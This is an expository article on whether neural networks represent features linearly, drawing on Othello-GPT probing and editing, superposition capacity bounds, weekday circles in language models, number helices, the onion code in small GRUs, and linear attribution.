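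Lee and colleagues describe as largely speculative the idea that networks tend to retrieve information in ways that take little computation. By itself, the idea also doesn't explain why researchers found a good linear map in language models from countries to capitals but not from companies to their CEOs, although the models had learned both relations well. How often the paired names occur together in the training data also seems to matter.

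Still, the argument helps explain which labels worked in Othello. Many neurons can use a disc's ownership to detect legal moves, and once the network represents ownership, it has no obvious use for the disc's absolute colour. We should therefore expect a linear probe to read ownership easily, but not necessarily colour.

### The argument from the training objective

A transformer's last step is also a matrix. Let $h(x)$ be the final activation for an input $x$, and let $u_y$ be the learned vector for a possible next token $y$. The network's prediction is

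$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h(x)\cdot u_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(h(x)\cdot u_{y'})}.$$

If we compare two tokens, the sum in the denominator cancels:

$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = h(x)\cdot(u_{y_1}-u_{y_0}).$$

If a network applies a linear map to its final activation and then a softmax, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" after a text such as "He is the" are exactly linear in that activation, whatever the network has learned.

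Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) built on this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. If the difference vectors for all the pairs point the same way, their common direction also works as a linear probe, because projecting $h(x)$ onto it gives the log-odds within each pair, up to a scale. Park and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a concept can be linear:

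- the pairs share a direction;
- a linear probe can measure the concept;
- adding a vector can change it.

They prove that a suitable inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) unifies these three senses. Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal directions.

This result doesn't prove that the pairs for a particular concept share a direction, so Park and colleagues tested that on Llama-2 7B. They found shared directions for gender, translation and country–capital pairs, among others, but not for part–whole pairs. Later work also weakened the evidence from orthogonality, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In Llama-2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016. The definition also doesn't extend easily to features without a natural opposite,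 such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) supplies the missing step, a reason for word pairs to share a direction. It models language as generated by hidden yes-or-no concepts, and shows that the softmax and the usual training loss then promote a linear structure in the activations that predict the next token. But the result depends on this model of language, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) notes that the model assumes binary variables. A weekday has seven values, and it isn't obvious that a network should treat it as several yes-or-no questions.

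Both results apply only to the final layer, as Lee and colleagues stress. Earlier activations pass through further non-linear layers before the network produces its output. Suppose a network scrambled its activations with an invertible non-linear map halfway through, and a later layer exactly undid the scrambling. Its predictions and training loss would be unchanged. Such a network might be hard to learn, but the training objective alone doesn't rule it out.

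In Othello-GPT, the training objective explains why the network represents legal moves linearly, but not why it represents the board that way. Whenever the network correctly gives a legal move a much higher probability than an illegal one, a linear function of the final activation distinguishes the two. But no output token means "D4 is mine", so the derivation doesn't cover who owns each square. The network also seems to use the board mostly in the middle layers, where the theorems don't apply.

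Experiments on language models show a similar mismatch. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering vectors for six traits, including truthfulness and refusal, worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues found that most of the non-linear representations researchers had reported were in the last layer, which they treat as an open problem. One possible explanation is that the last layers mainly hold information about the next token, so features the network needed earlier become harder to read. Li and colleagues' two-layer Othello probes also became less accurate after the last layer.

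Lee and colleagues offer one connection between reading and editing that holds at any layer. If a feature's value is its projection onto $v$, then adding $\alpha v$ changes that value by a predictable amount:

$$(x+\alpha v)\cdot v = x\cdot v + \alpha\,\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

But this only concerns the researcher's measurement, since later layers may read the feature along some other vector.

### How many features fit

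A language model presumably needs far more features than it has dimensions, so an obvious objection to linear codes is that they seem to waste space. Superposition can make room for the extra features, but only if the network can still read each one without too much interference from the rest.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* puts bounds on this. Let the activation be $x = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the features' directions and the $m$ entries of $z$ are their strengths. Each strength is between −1 and 1, and at most $k$ of them are non-zero on any input. Each feature must have a linear probe that recovers its strength to within $\varepsilon$ on every such input.

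The main theorem says that the number of dimensions $d$ required is at most of order

$$k^2\log m$$

and at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k},$$

for a fixed error $\varepsilon$ and as long as $m$ is large enough compared with $k$. Because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if few features are active at a time.

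The upper bound comes from choosing the directions at random. Each active feature interferes with the reading of any other in proportion to the overlap between their directions. In the worst case, all $k$ overlaps push the reading the same way, so each must be smaller than $\varepsilon/k$ to keep the total below $\varepsilon$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have overlaps of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, so making them smaller than $\varepsilon/k$ takes on the order of $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. The logarithm in the bound allows for the few unusually large overlaps that occur among so many pairs.

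The proof also shows that suitable directions exist whenever $d$ is greater than $4k^2\ln m/\varepsilon^2$. For features that are either 0 or 1, an error below 0.5 is enough to tell whether a feature is present, so we can set $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The table shows how many dimensions are then sufficient.

| Features stored | 5 active | 10 active | 20 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thousand | 3,684 | 14,737 | 58,946 |
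| One million | 5,526 | 22,105 | 88,419 |
| One trillion | 11,052 | 44,210 | 176,839 |

Going from a million features to a trillion only doubles the dimensions, but doubling the number of active features quadruples them.

These guarantees cover the worst input, and ordinary inputs should need much less because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. With 10 active features and random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the interference is typically about $\sqrt{10/4096} \approx 0.05$. A false reading would require interference ten times as large, so we would expect almost none even among a million features. In 512 dimensions, the typical interference is about 0.14, and roughly 170 of a million absent features would falsely read as present on each input.

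A non-linear decoder can work with fewer dimensions. Older results from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, show that about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough if the decoder can search for a sparse set of features that fits the activation. With a million features, going from 10 to 20 active ones slightly less than doubles this number. But the decoder must solve an optimisation problem for every activation, which a neuron can't do in one step.

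The paper also proves that adding a threshold and a ReLU to each linear probe doesn't significantly increase the number of features. A single neuron therefore has roughly the same limit as a linear probe. The paper doesn't establish how much a two-layer decoder could gain, so we don't know how far an MLP could exceed the linear limit.

The capacity result counters an objection to linear codes but doesn't give a reason to expect them. If anything, the gap between linear and non-linear decoding favours non-linear codes when a network is short of dimensions and many features are active at once. (The theorem covers only how a network reads features that it stores as a sum of directions, so it doesn't apply to non-linear storage.) The capacity result also has little bearing on the Othello board, where about 34 discs are present on average. The random construction would need nearly 90,000 dimensions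 to guarantee accurate readings of 128 features with that many active at once, but 128 orthogonal directions fit easily into 512 dimensions.

The same paper shows that speaking of "the" direction of a feature can be misleading. For example, a network could write feature $i$ along $c_i + 3a^*$ while its probe is $c_i + 3b^*$, where the $c_i$, $a^*$ and $b^*$ are unit vectors, all nearly orthogonal to one another. The probes still read the features accurately, but any two features' writing directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while each probe has a similarity of only about 0.1 with its own feature's writing direction. This is impossible if the writing directions and probes must all have a length close to 1.

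### Whether the hypothesis can fail

Because relabelling succeeded in Othello, the linear representation hypothesis could be accused of being circular. If we can choose any labels, we could define a feature as "the seventeenth number in the activation", and it would be perfectly linear in every network. The hypothesis is informative only if we have a reason for choosing the labels other than that they make it true.

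How linear a feature looks can depend on the data used to test it. Wattenberg gives the example of a neuron that holds the squared distance $r^2$ between two objects. Suppose a researcher tests whether this neuron represents the distance $r$ linearly. If the distances in the data are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best linear prediction of $r$ from $r^2$ explains 99.3% of the variation in $r$, so distance looks almost perfectly linear. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it explains only 93.8%.

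Newton's law of gravitation doesn't settle which label is natural either. It uses the squared distance, but a network could also compute the force by adding logarithms:

$$\log F = \log G + \log m_1 + \log m_2 - 2\log r.$$

For that network, the useful quantity would be $\log r$. To find out which quantity a network uses, a researcher has to look at what its later layers do with the number.

In Othello, the relative labels are much less arbitrary than the charge of circularity suggests. They are computed from the original labels and whose turn it is, using the same rule for all 64 squares. A researcher couldn't tune such a rule to fit individual squares, yet it made the linear probes nearly perfect.

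The new labels also led to two falsifiable predictions, and both were correct. The first was that the direction for black on Black's moves would be the opposite of the direction on White's moves. The second was that adding an ownership vector would change which moves the network treated as legal. If the labels had only been a convenient way to describe the activations, there would have been no reason to expect the later layers to respond correctly to the added vector.

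Nanda and colleagues also tested the direction for "flipped", which marks the discs that the latest move turned over. They chose a disc that had just flipped, subtracted this direction for its square, and checked whether the network then predicted moves for the board without that flip. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. This effect is clear but weaker than that of editing ownership directly, possibly because the network had already used the flip to update the disc's owner.

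These tests support the claim about ownership in Othello-GPT more than they support the general hypothesis. Olah reportedly exposed the general hypothesis to refutation by predicting a linear representation beforehand, but if nobody had found labels that worked, a supporter could have said that researchers should keep looking. Lee and colleagues similarly complain that a supporter of the weak form can dismiss any counterexample by saying it wasn't one of the features in question.

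They propose that researchers stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general, and instead fix the network, the layer, the feature and the data before making a claim. A feature with true value $y$ is then linearly represented if some matrix $W$ and constant $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[\ell(Wx+b,\ y)\bigr]\le \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\ell$ measures the error and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the researcher will accept. For an Othello board, the left-hand side can be the share of squares the probe gets wrong. Showing that the network also uses the feature requires an intervention that changes the output in the expected way.

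With a tolerance of 1% on random games, ownership passes in the later layers of Othello-GPT and colour fails at every layer. With a tolerance of 10%, ownership already passes after the first layer. Researchers therefore have to choose the tolerance before they see the results, or they could adjust it to get the answer they want. The conclusion can also change with the network, since Karvonen got poor results from linear probes on the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games.

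Work on language shows that evidence for linearity also depends on the feature and the data. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", but less than 30% in a larger and more varied test. The same name can also refer to different features. "Gender" may mean the difference between king and queen in one study and stereotypes about nurses in another, so showing that one is linear doesn't show that the other is.

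Some researchers instead use statistical tests, such as whether a linear probe does better than it would with shuffled labels. Lee and colleagues point out that these tests can only reject a particular alternative. For example, Li and colleagues' linear probes for black and white beat the random-weight baseline by about 7 percentage points. With so many squares in the test set, that difference would almost certainly be statistically significant, but it wouldn't show that the network represents colour linearly.

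Lee and colleagues' standard makes individual claims testable, but it splits the hypothesis into a long list of separate facts. They concede that nobody can yet explain why a feature is linear in one combination of network, layer and data but not in another. The argument from architecture suggests one possible rule, that a feature should be more linear when more of the network's later parts use it. A researcher could test this by counting how many neurons and heads respond to each of a large set of features and comparing the counts with the accuracy of linear probes. If features used by many parts were no more linear than features used by one, that would be evidence against the argument. It would be hard to explain this result away by relabeling the features if the researcher had fixed the list in advance.

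## Features in other networks: which are linear and which are not

Outside Othello, the evidence on whether networks represent features linearly comes from separate case studies, most of which cover a few features in a few networks. Researchers found single directions in some studies, and circles, helices and more unusual codes in others.

### Planned moves in Sokoban

The closest parallel to the Othello result comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves around a walled 8×8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Planning ahead matters because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move would do. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries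 an internal state from one move to the next. This state has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and the network updates them three times before each move.

The researchers looked for two features of each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each feature can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so a probe that predicts them well is reading something like a plan.

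Each probe was linear and received only the 32 numbers for one square. It had 160 weights, 32 for each of five possible answers, and used the same weights on all 64 squares. It did far better than a linear probe on the same square of the raw puzzle, but that is a weak baseline because one square contains no information about the walls and boxes around it. When the researchers also gave the probes the eight neighbouring squares, the raw-puzzle probe improved a lot and the probe on the agent's state hardly improved. The network had apparently already brought the relevant information to each square. The probes on the agent's state also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates to improve its plan.

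To test whether the agent uses these features, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent itself in one set of 200 levels and for a box in another set of 200. The table compares the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar length.

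| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can be enough to send the agent the other way. Their success varied widely from one set of vectors to the next, so the smallest gap, for boxes in layer 1, is weak evidence by itself. The other gaps are large, so a fixed vector can be used both to read and to edit the agent's plans. In Othello-GPT, the ownership direction is different for every square, but the agent's state has a separate place for each square, so one set of vectors works for the whole grid.

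### Single directions in language models

Lee and colleagues list eleven studies that found linear features in language models, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political leaning. For sentiment, both probes and edits worked best in the middle layers. Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening that direction steered the model's text towards the bridge.

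In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B represents the time of day. They gave it sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days. They took the activation at the name of the day and found the direction along which it varied most. Differences between clock times accounted for about 99% of the variation along that direction.

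They then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Adding a vector that pointed from "early" to "late" moved the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the reverse edit moved it 1.8 hours earlier. A random vector of the same length changed it by less than two minutes. One direction was enough to shift the model's predictions between earlier and later, though this doesn't prove that the hours lie in order along a line.

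### Days of the week on a circle

The same model arranges the days of the week roughly in a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder can use only a few directions at a time, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar directions. A group of similar directions may therefore belong to a single larger feature. The paper ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how badly they split into simpler parts, and the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century came 9th, 28th and 15th.

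Suppose the days lie at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. If Monday is day 0 and $p$ and $q$ are orthogonal directions of length 1, the activation for day $k$ is

$$x_k = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)p + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)q.$$

| Day | Along $p$ | Along $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
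| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

All seven points lie in a two-dimensional linear subspace. A linear probe with two outputs can recover both coordinates, and one with seven outputs can identify the day by taking the dot product of the activation with each $x_k$, since the result is largest for the correct day.

A single direction isn't enough. Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading along $p$, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. Tilting the direction slightly breaks the ties, but it puts the days in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

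Editing has a similar problem. Turning Monday into Tuesday requires adding (−0.38, 0.78), but turning Thursday into Friday requires adding (0, −0.87). No fixed vector can move every day forward by one, because seven such moves must return to the start, and adding the same nonzero vector seven times never does. Rotating the plane by a seventh of a turn moves every day forward by one, and a network can do that with one matrix.

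The paper used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether models use the circles. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give.

In Llama and Mistral, the researchers changed the day by replacing its position on the circle and setting the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers this worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the new day, so the circle carries enough information for the model to answer. But because the edit removed every other source of information about the day, it doesn't show that the model normally does its arithmetic by going around the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues as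 evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without computing with it.

### Circle or spokes

If the circle represents time continuously, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also have a meaning. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

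Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of about the same size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by at most about a minute.

They also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each of the seven days and large between them. This pattern continued outside the circle, so a map of the model's sensitivity showed seven spokes with a day on each. When a sentence left the day uncertain ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activation stayed near the spoke for one of the two days instead of moving to a point between them. It also moved towards the centre, by 21% to 27% when the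 two days were equally likely.

This makes the days look more like ordinary linear features than the circle suggested. Each day has a direction, and the distance from the centre indicates how certain the day is. We could describe the plane as seven directions in superposition rather than one two-dimensional feature. But that description leaves out the calendar order, which is visible in the plane because neighbouring days overlap much more than distant ones.

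Gupta and colleagues note limits to this finding. Days are discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently. It is also unclear why activations are less sensitive in some regions than in others, and the pattern shrank when the researchers excluded the names of the days from the model's output.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers give stronger evidence of a feature with several dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. They modelled the activation at a number $a$ as

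$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad B(a) = \Bigl[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Bigr]_{T\,=\,2,\,5,\,10,\,100}.$$

$B(a)$ has nine entries, one for $a$ itself and two for each of the four periods $T$. The matrix $C$ turns these entries into an activation. With a single period, the points would lie on a helix, because they would go around a circle while moving steadily along a line.

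The period-10 circle holds the last digit. For 37 + 45, the number 37 lies at 252° and 45 lies at 180°. Together they make 432°, which is the same as 72°, the position for a last digit of 2. On the period-100 circle, 133.2° and 162° add up to 295.2°, which is the position of 82. A linear map alone can't add two angles that both vary, because

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

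contains products. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this step mainly to the MLPs in layers 14 to 18, after attention heads have brought both numbers to the last position.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix for the right one. They measured how much this raised the right answer's logit. The table gives the largest effect in any layer of GPT-J, for addition and five other tasks, as a percentage of the largest effect of copying in the whole activation for the right number. A figure above 100% means that the fit worked better than the real activation. The principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most, and the polynomial uses powers of $a$ instead of circles. Both have as many terms as the helix.

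| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding $b$ to $a$ | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| Subtracting 23 from $a$ | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| Dividing $a$ by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| Multiplying $a$ by 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solving $x - a = 0$ | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

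For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect of the whole activation, and more than the principal components do. A helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the flexibility of nine terms doesn't explain the result by itself. For three of the other tasks, the principal components recover more than the helix, which suggests that the model also stores something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

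A single direction in GPT-J tracks the size of a number fairly well up to 99, so a linear probe could read it. But removing that direction from the fit makes little difference (82% without it and 86% with it for addition), partly because the period-100 circle also encodes size. A researcher who had found only this direction might have concluded that the model adds numbers by moving along it. Only one direction is needed to represent whether a number is even, because $\cos(\pi a)$ is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, and $\sin(\pi a)$ is always 0.

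### Why a network might bend a line

Other quantities also seem to lie on curves. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a curved family of features that a language model uses to track the length of a line of text. According to Gupta and colleagues, Modell and colleagues (2025) formalised the general idea by relating the shape of the activations to the structure of the feature.

A curve has an advantage over a straight line that we can see in a single neuron. If the numbers from 0 to 99 lie on a line, a neuron that takes one weighted sum and applies a ReLU can respond to "more than 40" or "less than 40", but not to "about 40". If they lie on a circle with period 100, it can compute

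$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a-40)}{100} - 0.95\right),$$

which is positive only from 35 to 45. The cosine here is just a weighted sum of the two coordinates of $a$. So a curve gives each neuron access to a narrow range of values, and it takes far fewer dimensions than a separate direction for every value would. It still fits the argument from architecture, because the neuron reads it with one matrix.

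### The onion code

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a representation that isn't linear even if each feature is allowed two or three dimensions. They trained GRUs, an older type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The network has to hold the whole list in one state before it starts repeating. As it repeats the list, each symbol it produces becomes its next input.

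The smallest networks used the same directions for every place in the list and stored later symbols at a smaller scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. The natural linear solution would give each place its own subspace.

They also built a toy version in which each symbol has 0.4 times the scale of the one before:

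$$h = e_1 + 0.4\,e_2 + 0.16\,e_3 + \dots$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector for the symbol in place $t$. Suppose the symbols A and B have orthogonal vectors of length 1 and the list is B, A, B. The state is then 1.16 along B and 0.4 along A. The B component is larger, so the network produces B and subtracts 1 from that component, leaving 0.16 along B and 0.4 along A. It then produces A and subtracts 0.4, which leaves 0.16 for the last B. This works for lists of any length, up to the numerical precision of the state, because the scales of all later symbols add up to at most 0.67 times the scale of the current one. With a factor above 0.5, the scales of a long run of later symbols could add up to more than the current one.

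A linear probe can read the first symbol but not the second, as we can see from the four possible lists of two symbols:

| List | Along A | Along B | First symbol | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, B | 0 | 1.4 | B | B |
| B, A | 0.4 | 1.0 | B | A |
| A, B | 1.0 | 0.4 | A | B |
| A, A | 1.4 | 0 | A | A |

The four states lie on a straight line. The first symbol changes once along the line, so a linear score with a cut-off in the middle can read it. The second symbol changes three times, so a linear score can't read it, because the score can cross its cut-off only once along a line.

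We can still change the second symbol from B to A by adding a fixed vector, 0.4 times the difference between the vectors for A and B. In the toy version, the second symbol is therefore linearly editable but not linearly decodable.

The table gives the results for the real networks, in percent. For the linear edits, training searches for the best subspaces, and the edit then replaces the part of the state that belongs to one symbol or to a pair of neighbouring symbols. The onion edit adds the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled by position in the list.

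| Size of state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists repeated correctly | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear edit, single symbols | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear edit, pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Non-linear (MLP) probe | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
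| Onion probe | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the two smallest networks, the linear edits and probes fail almost completely, and so does an ordinary non-linear probe. This makes the case harder than black and white in Othello-GPT. The onion probe succeeds because it removes one symbol at a time. The onion edit also works on the large networks, where symbols have their own subspaces, so its success on the small networks identifies the code only because the linear methods fail there.

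Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a shortage of space, because a linear code needs a separate direction for every symbol in every place (270 in all), while an onion code needs only 30. A shortage of space can't be the whole explanation, because networks of size 64 that they trained without feeding back the network's output during the repetition repeated the lists perfectly, and a linear probe decoded 89% of them. A linear code therefore fits into 64 dimensions. The small networks seem to have used the onion code because receiving their own output let them remove one symbol at a time.

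Transformers probably have little use for such a code, because attention can fetch an earlier symbol directly from that symbol's position, so a transformer doesn't have to pack a list into one vector. Csordás and colleagues think onion codes could still appear in large language models, which have very many features for the size of their residual stream, but they did not test this. Lee and colleagues' survey lists the onion code only for GRUs. The closest parallel in the transformers above is the weekday circle, where distance from the centre encodes how certain the day is, though direction still encodes which day it is.

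### Features that are linear only under some conditions

The same kind of fact can be linear for some pairs of words and not for others. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues (2025) on relations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, the researchers looked for one matrix $W$ and one vector $b$ such that

$$h_{\text{object}} = W h_{\text{subject}} + b,$$

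where $h_{\text{subject}}$ is the activation for "France" in a middle layer, for example, and $h_{\text{object}}$ is the final activation for "Paris". Such a map tended to exist when the pairs often occurred together in the training data, and not when they rarely did.

"Linear" has a different meaning here than in Othello. The whole relation shares one map, $W$, but $W$ has millions of entries and there need not be any direction that represents "capital". It's also unclear whether frequency is the cause, because the two relations differ in other ways. For example, companies replace their CEOs much more often than countries move their capitals. To settle this, researchers would have to train models on data that differ only in how often the pairs occur. If frequency matters, it might help explain why Karvonen got poor results from linear probes on the Othello network trained on the small set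 of human games.

The surrounding text also affects a probe's output. Gupta and colleagues collected almost 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. The researchers then made seven versions of each excerpt, one ending in each day, and subtracted their average activation, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. Most of the text's effect was therefore to shift all seven days together. A probe with fixed boundaries could misclassify the day in an unusual context, even though the differences between the days had hardly changed.

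It would be worse for a probe if the direction changed its meaning, and Lampinen and colleagues (2026) report that this can happen in language models during a conversation. A probe fitted to the beginning of a conversation could then give the wrong answer later. In Othello-GPT, the direction for "black rather than white" similarly reverses with every move, because the network tracks whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is. A direction that appears to reverse during a conversation might also track something relative, such as what is true in a story that the speakers have made up. There would then still be a fixed direction, but researchers would have to work out what it represents.

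### What is left of the strong and weak forms

If the strong form means that every feature has a single direction, numbers are a sufficient counterexample. The usual example, the weekday circle, is now less convincing because the model seems to treat it as seven separate directions.

Circles and helices are still linear in Olah's wider sense. If the strong form allows multidimensional features, the onion code is the only clear exception among these cases, and it comes from small recurrent networks trained on an artificial task. Even there, the symbol the network must produce next has to be linearly readable, because the output layer is a matrix followed by a softmax. The symbols it will produce later are the ones a linear probe can't read. This fits the argument that networks represent a feature linearly when later parts of the network have to read it.

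The linear cases only add examples for the weak form. It is harder to judge whether most features are linear, because the published cases are not a random sample. Researchers mostly search with linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which are better at finding linear features, and in the smallest GRUs even a non-linear probe would have missed the onion code. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found few interpretable multi-dimensional features, and it is unclear whether such features are rare or its method fails to find them.

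## What linearity gives to attribution

Attribution divides the credit for a probe's reading, such as that D4 holds one of my discs, among the parts of the network that contributed to it. A linear probe makes this division exact, because the residual stream is the sum of the parts' outputs, and the probe can be applied to each output separately and the results added.

### Dividing a reading into shares

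At one position, let $e$ be the embedding, including the vector that marks the move's place in the sequence. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the vectors that attention heads and MLPs have added so far. Then

$$x = e + c_1 + \dots + c_n,$$

and a reading along a probe direction $p$ splits into

$$p\cdot x = p\cdot e + p\cdot c_1 + \dots + p\cdot c_n.$$

Each term on the right is one part's share of the reading. The parts don't have to be linear, because an MLP's share depends only on its output vector, not on how it computed that vector. We can also divide the shares further, because an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons (plus a constant) and a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to.

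Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the residual stream has only two entries and $p = (2, -1)$:

| Part | Vector written | Share of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Attention head | (2, 1) | 3 |
| MLP | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| Total | (2, 2) | 2 |

Now suppose that the probe applies a ReLU to the same weighted sum and reports $\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x)$. The result is still 2, but there is no longer a unique way to divide it. If we start from nothing, add the parts one at a time and credit each with the change it makes, the shares depend on the order:

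| Order | Embedding | Attention head | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, head, MLP | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| MLP, head, embedding | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MLP, embedding, head | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Removing one part at a time from the full sum gives changes of 1, 2 and −2, which don't add up to 2. We could average over all orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does, but other conventions would give different answers. With the linear probe, all these methods give the same shares.

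The two-layer probes of Li and colleagues have this problem because they pass the activation through many ReLUs. There is no unique way to divide their reading of "D4 is black" among the parts of the network, whereas a reading of "D4 is mine rather than yours" along a fixed direction divides exactly. (Even for a linear probe, this applies only to the scores before the softmax, not to the probabilities.)

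Nanda pointed out that this is the same calculation as direct logit attribution, with the probe's direction in place of a token's output vector. Direct logit attribution is a standard method for dividing a token's logit (its score before the softmax) among the parts of a network. In one game, he projected the output of each attention layer and MLP onto the board directions. The MLPs contributed almost nothing to the ownership of most squares, but they strongly affected a stripe of discs that the opponent had just flipped. He suggested that MLPs work out which discs a move flips and attention heads combine the results, though one game isn't enough to establish this.

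### How Othello-GPT recognises empty squares

Nanda and colleagues used the additive structure to explain how the network tracks empty squares. Each move fills one square for good, so an attention head can tell later positions that the square is no longer empty by copying the move to them. For a move $m$ and a head $h$ in the first layer, they calculated the vector that the head writes when it attends to that move:

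$$\mathrm{Played}_h(m) = \mathrm{Emb}[m]\,V_h\,O_h.$$

Here $\mathrm{Emb}[m]$ is the embedding of the move, $V_h$ determines what the head reads, and $O_h$ determines what it writes. If this vector means "played", it should point away from the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, while two random directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in size. (The paper's formula takes the maximum over heads, presumably meaning the head with the strongest match, whatever its sign.)

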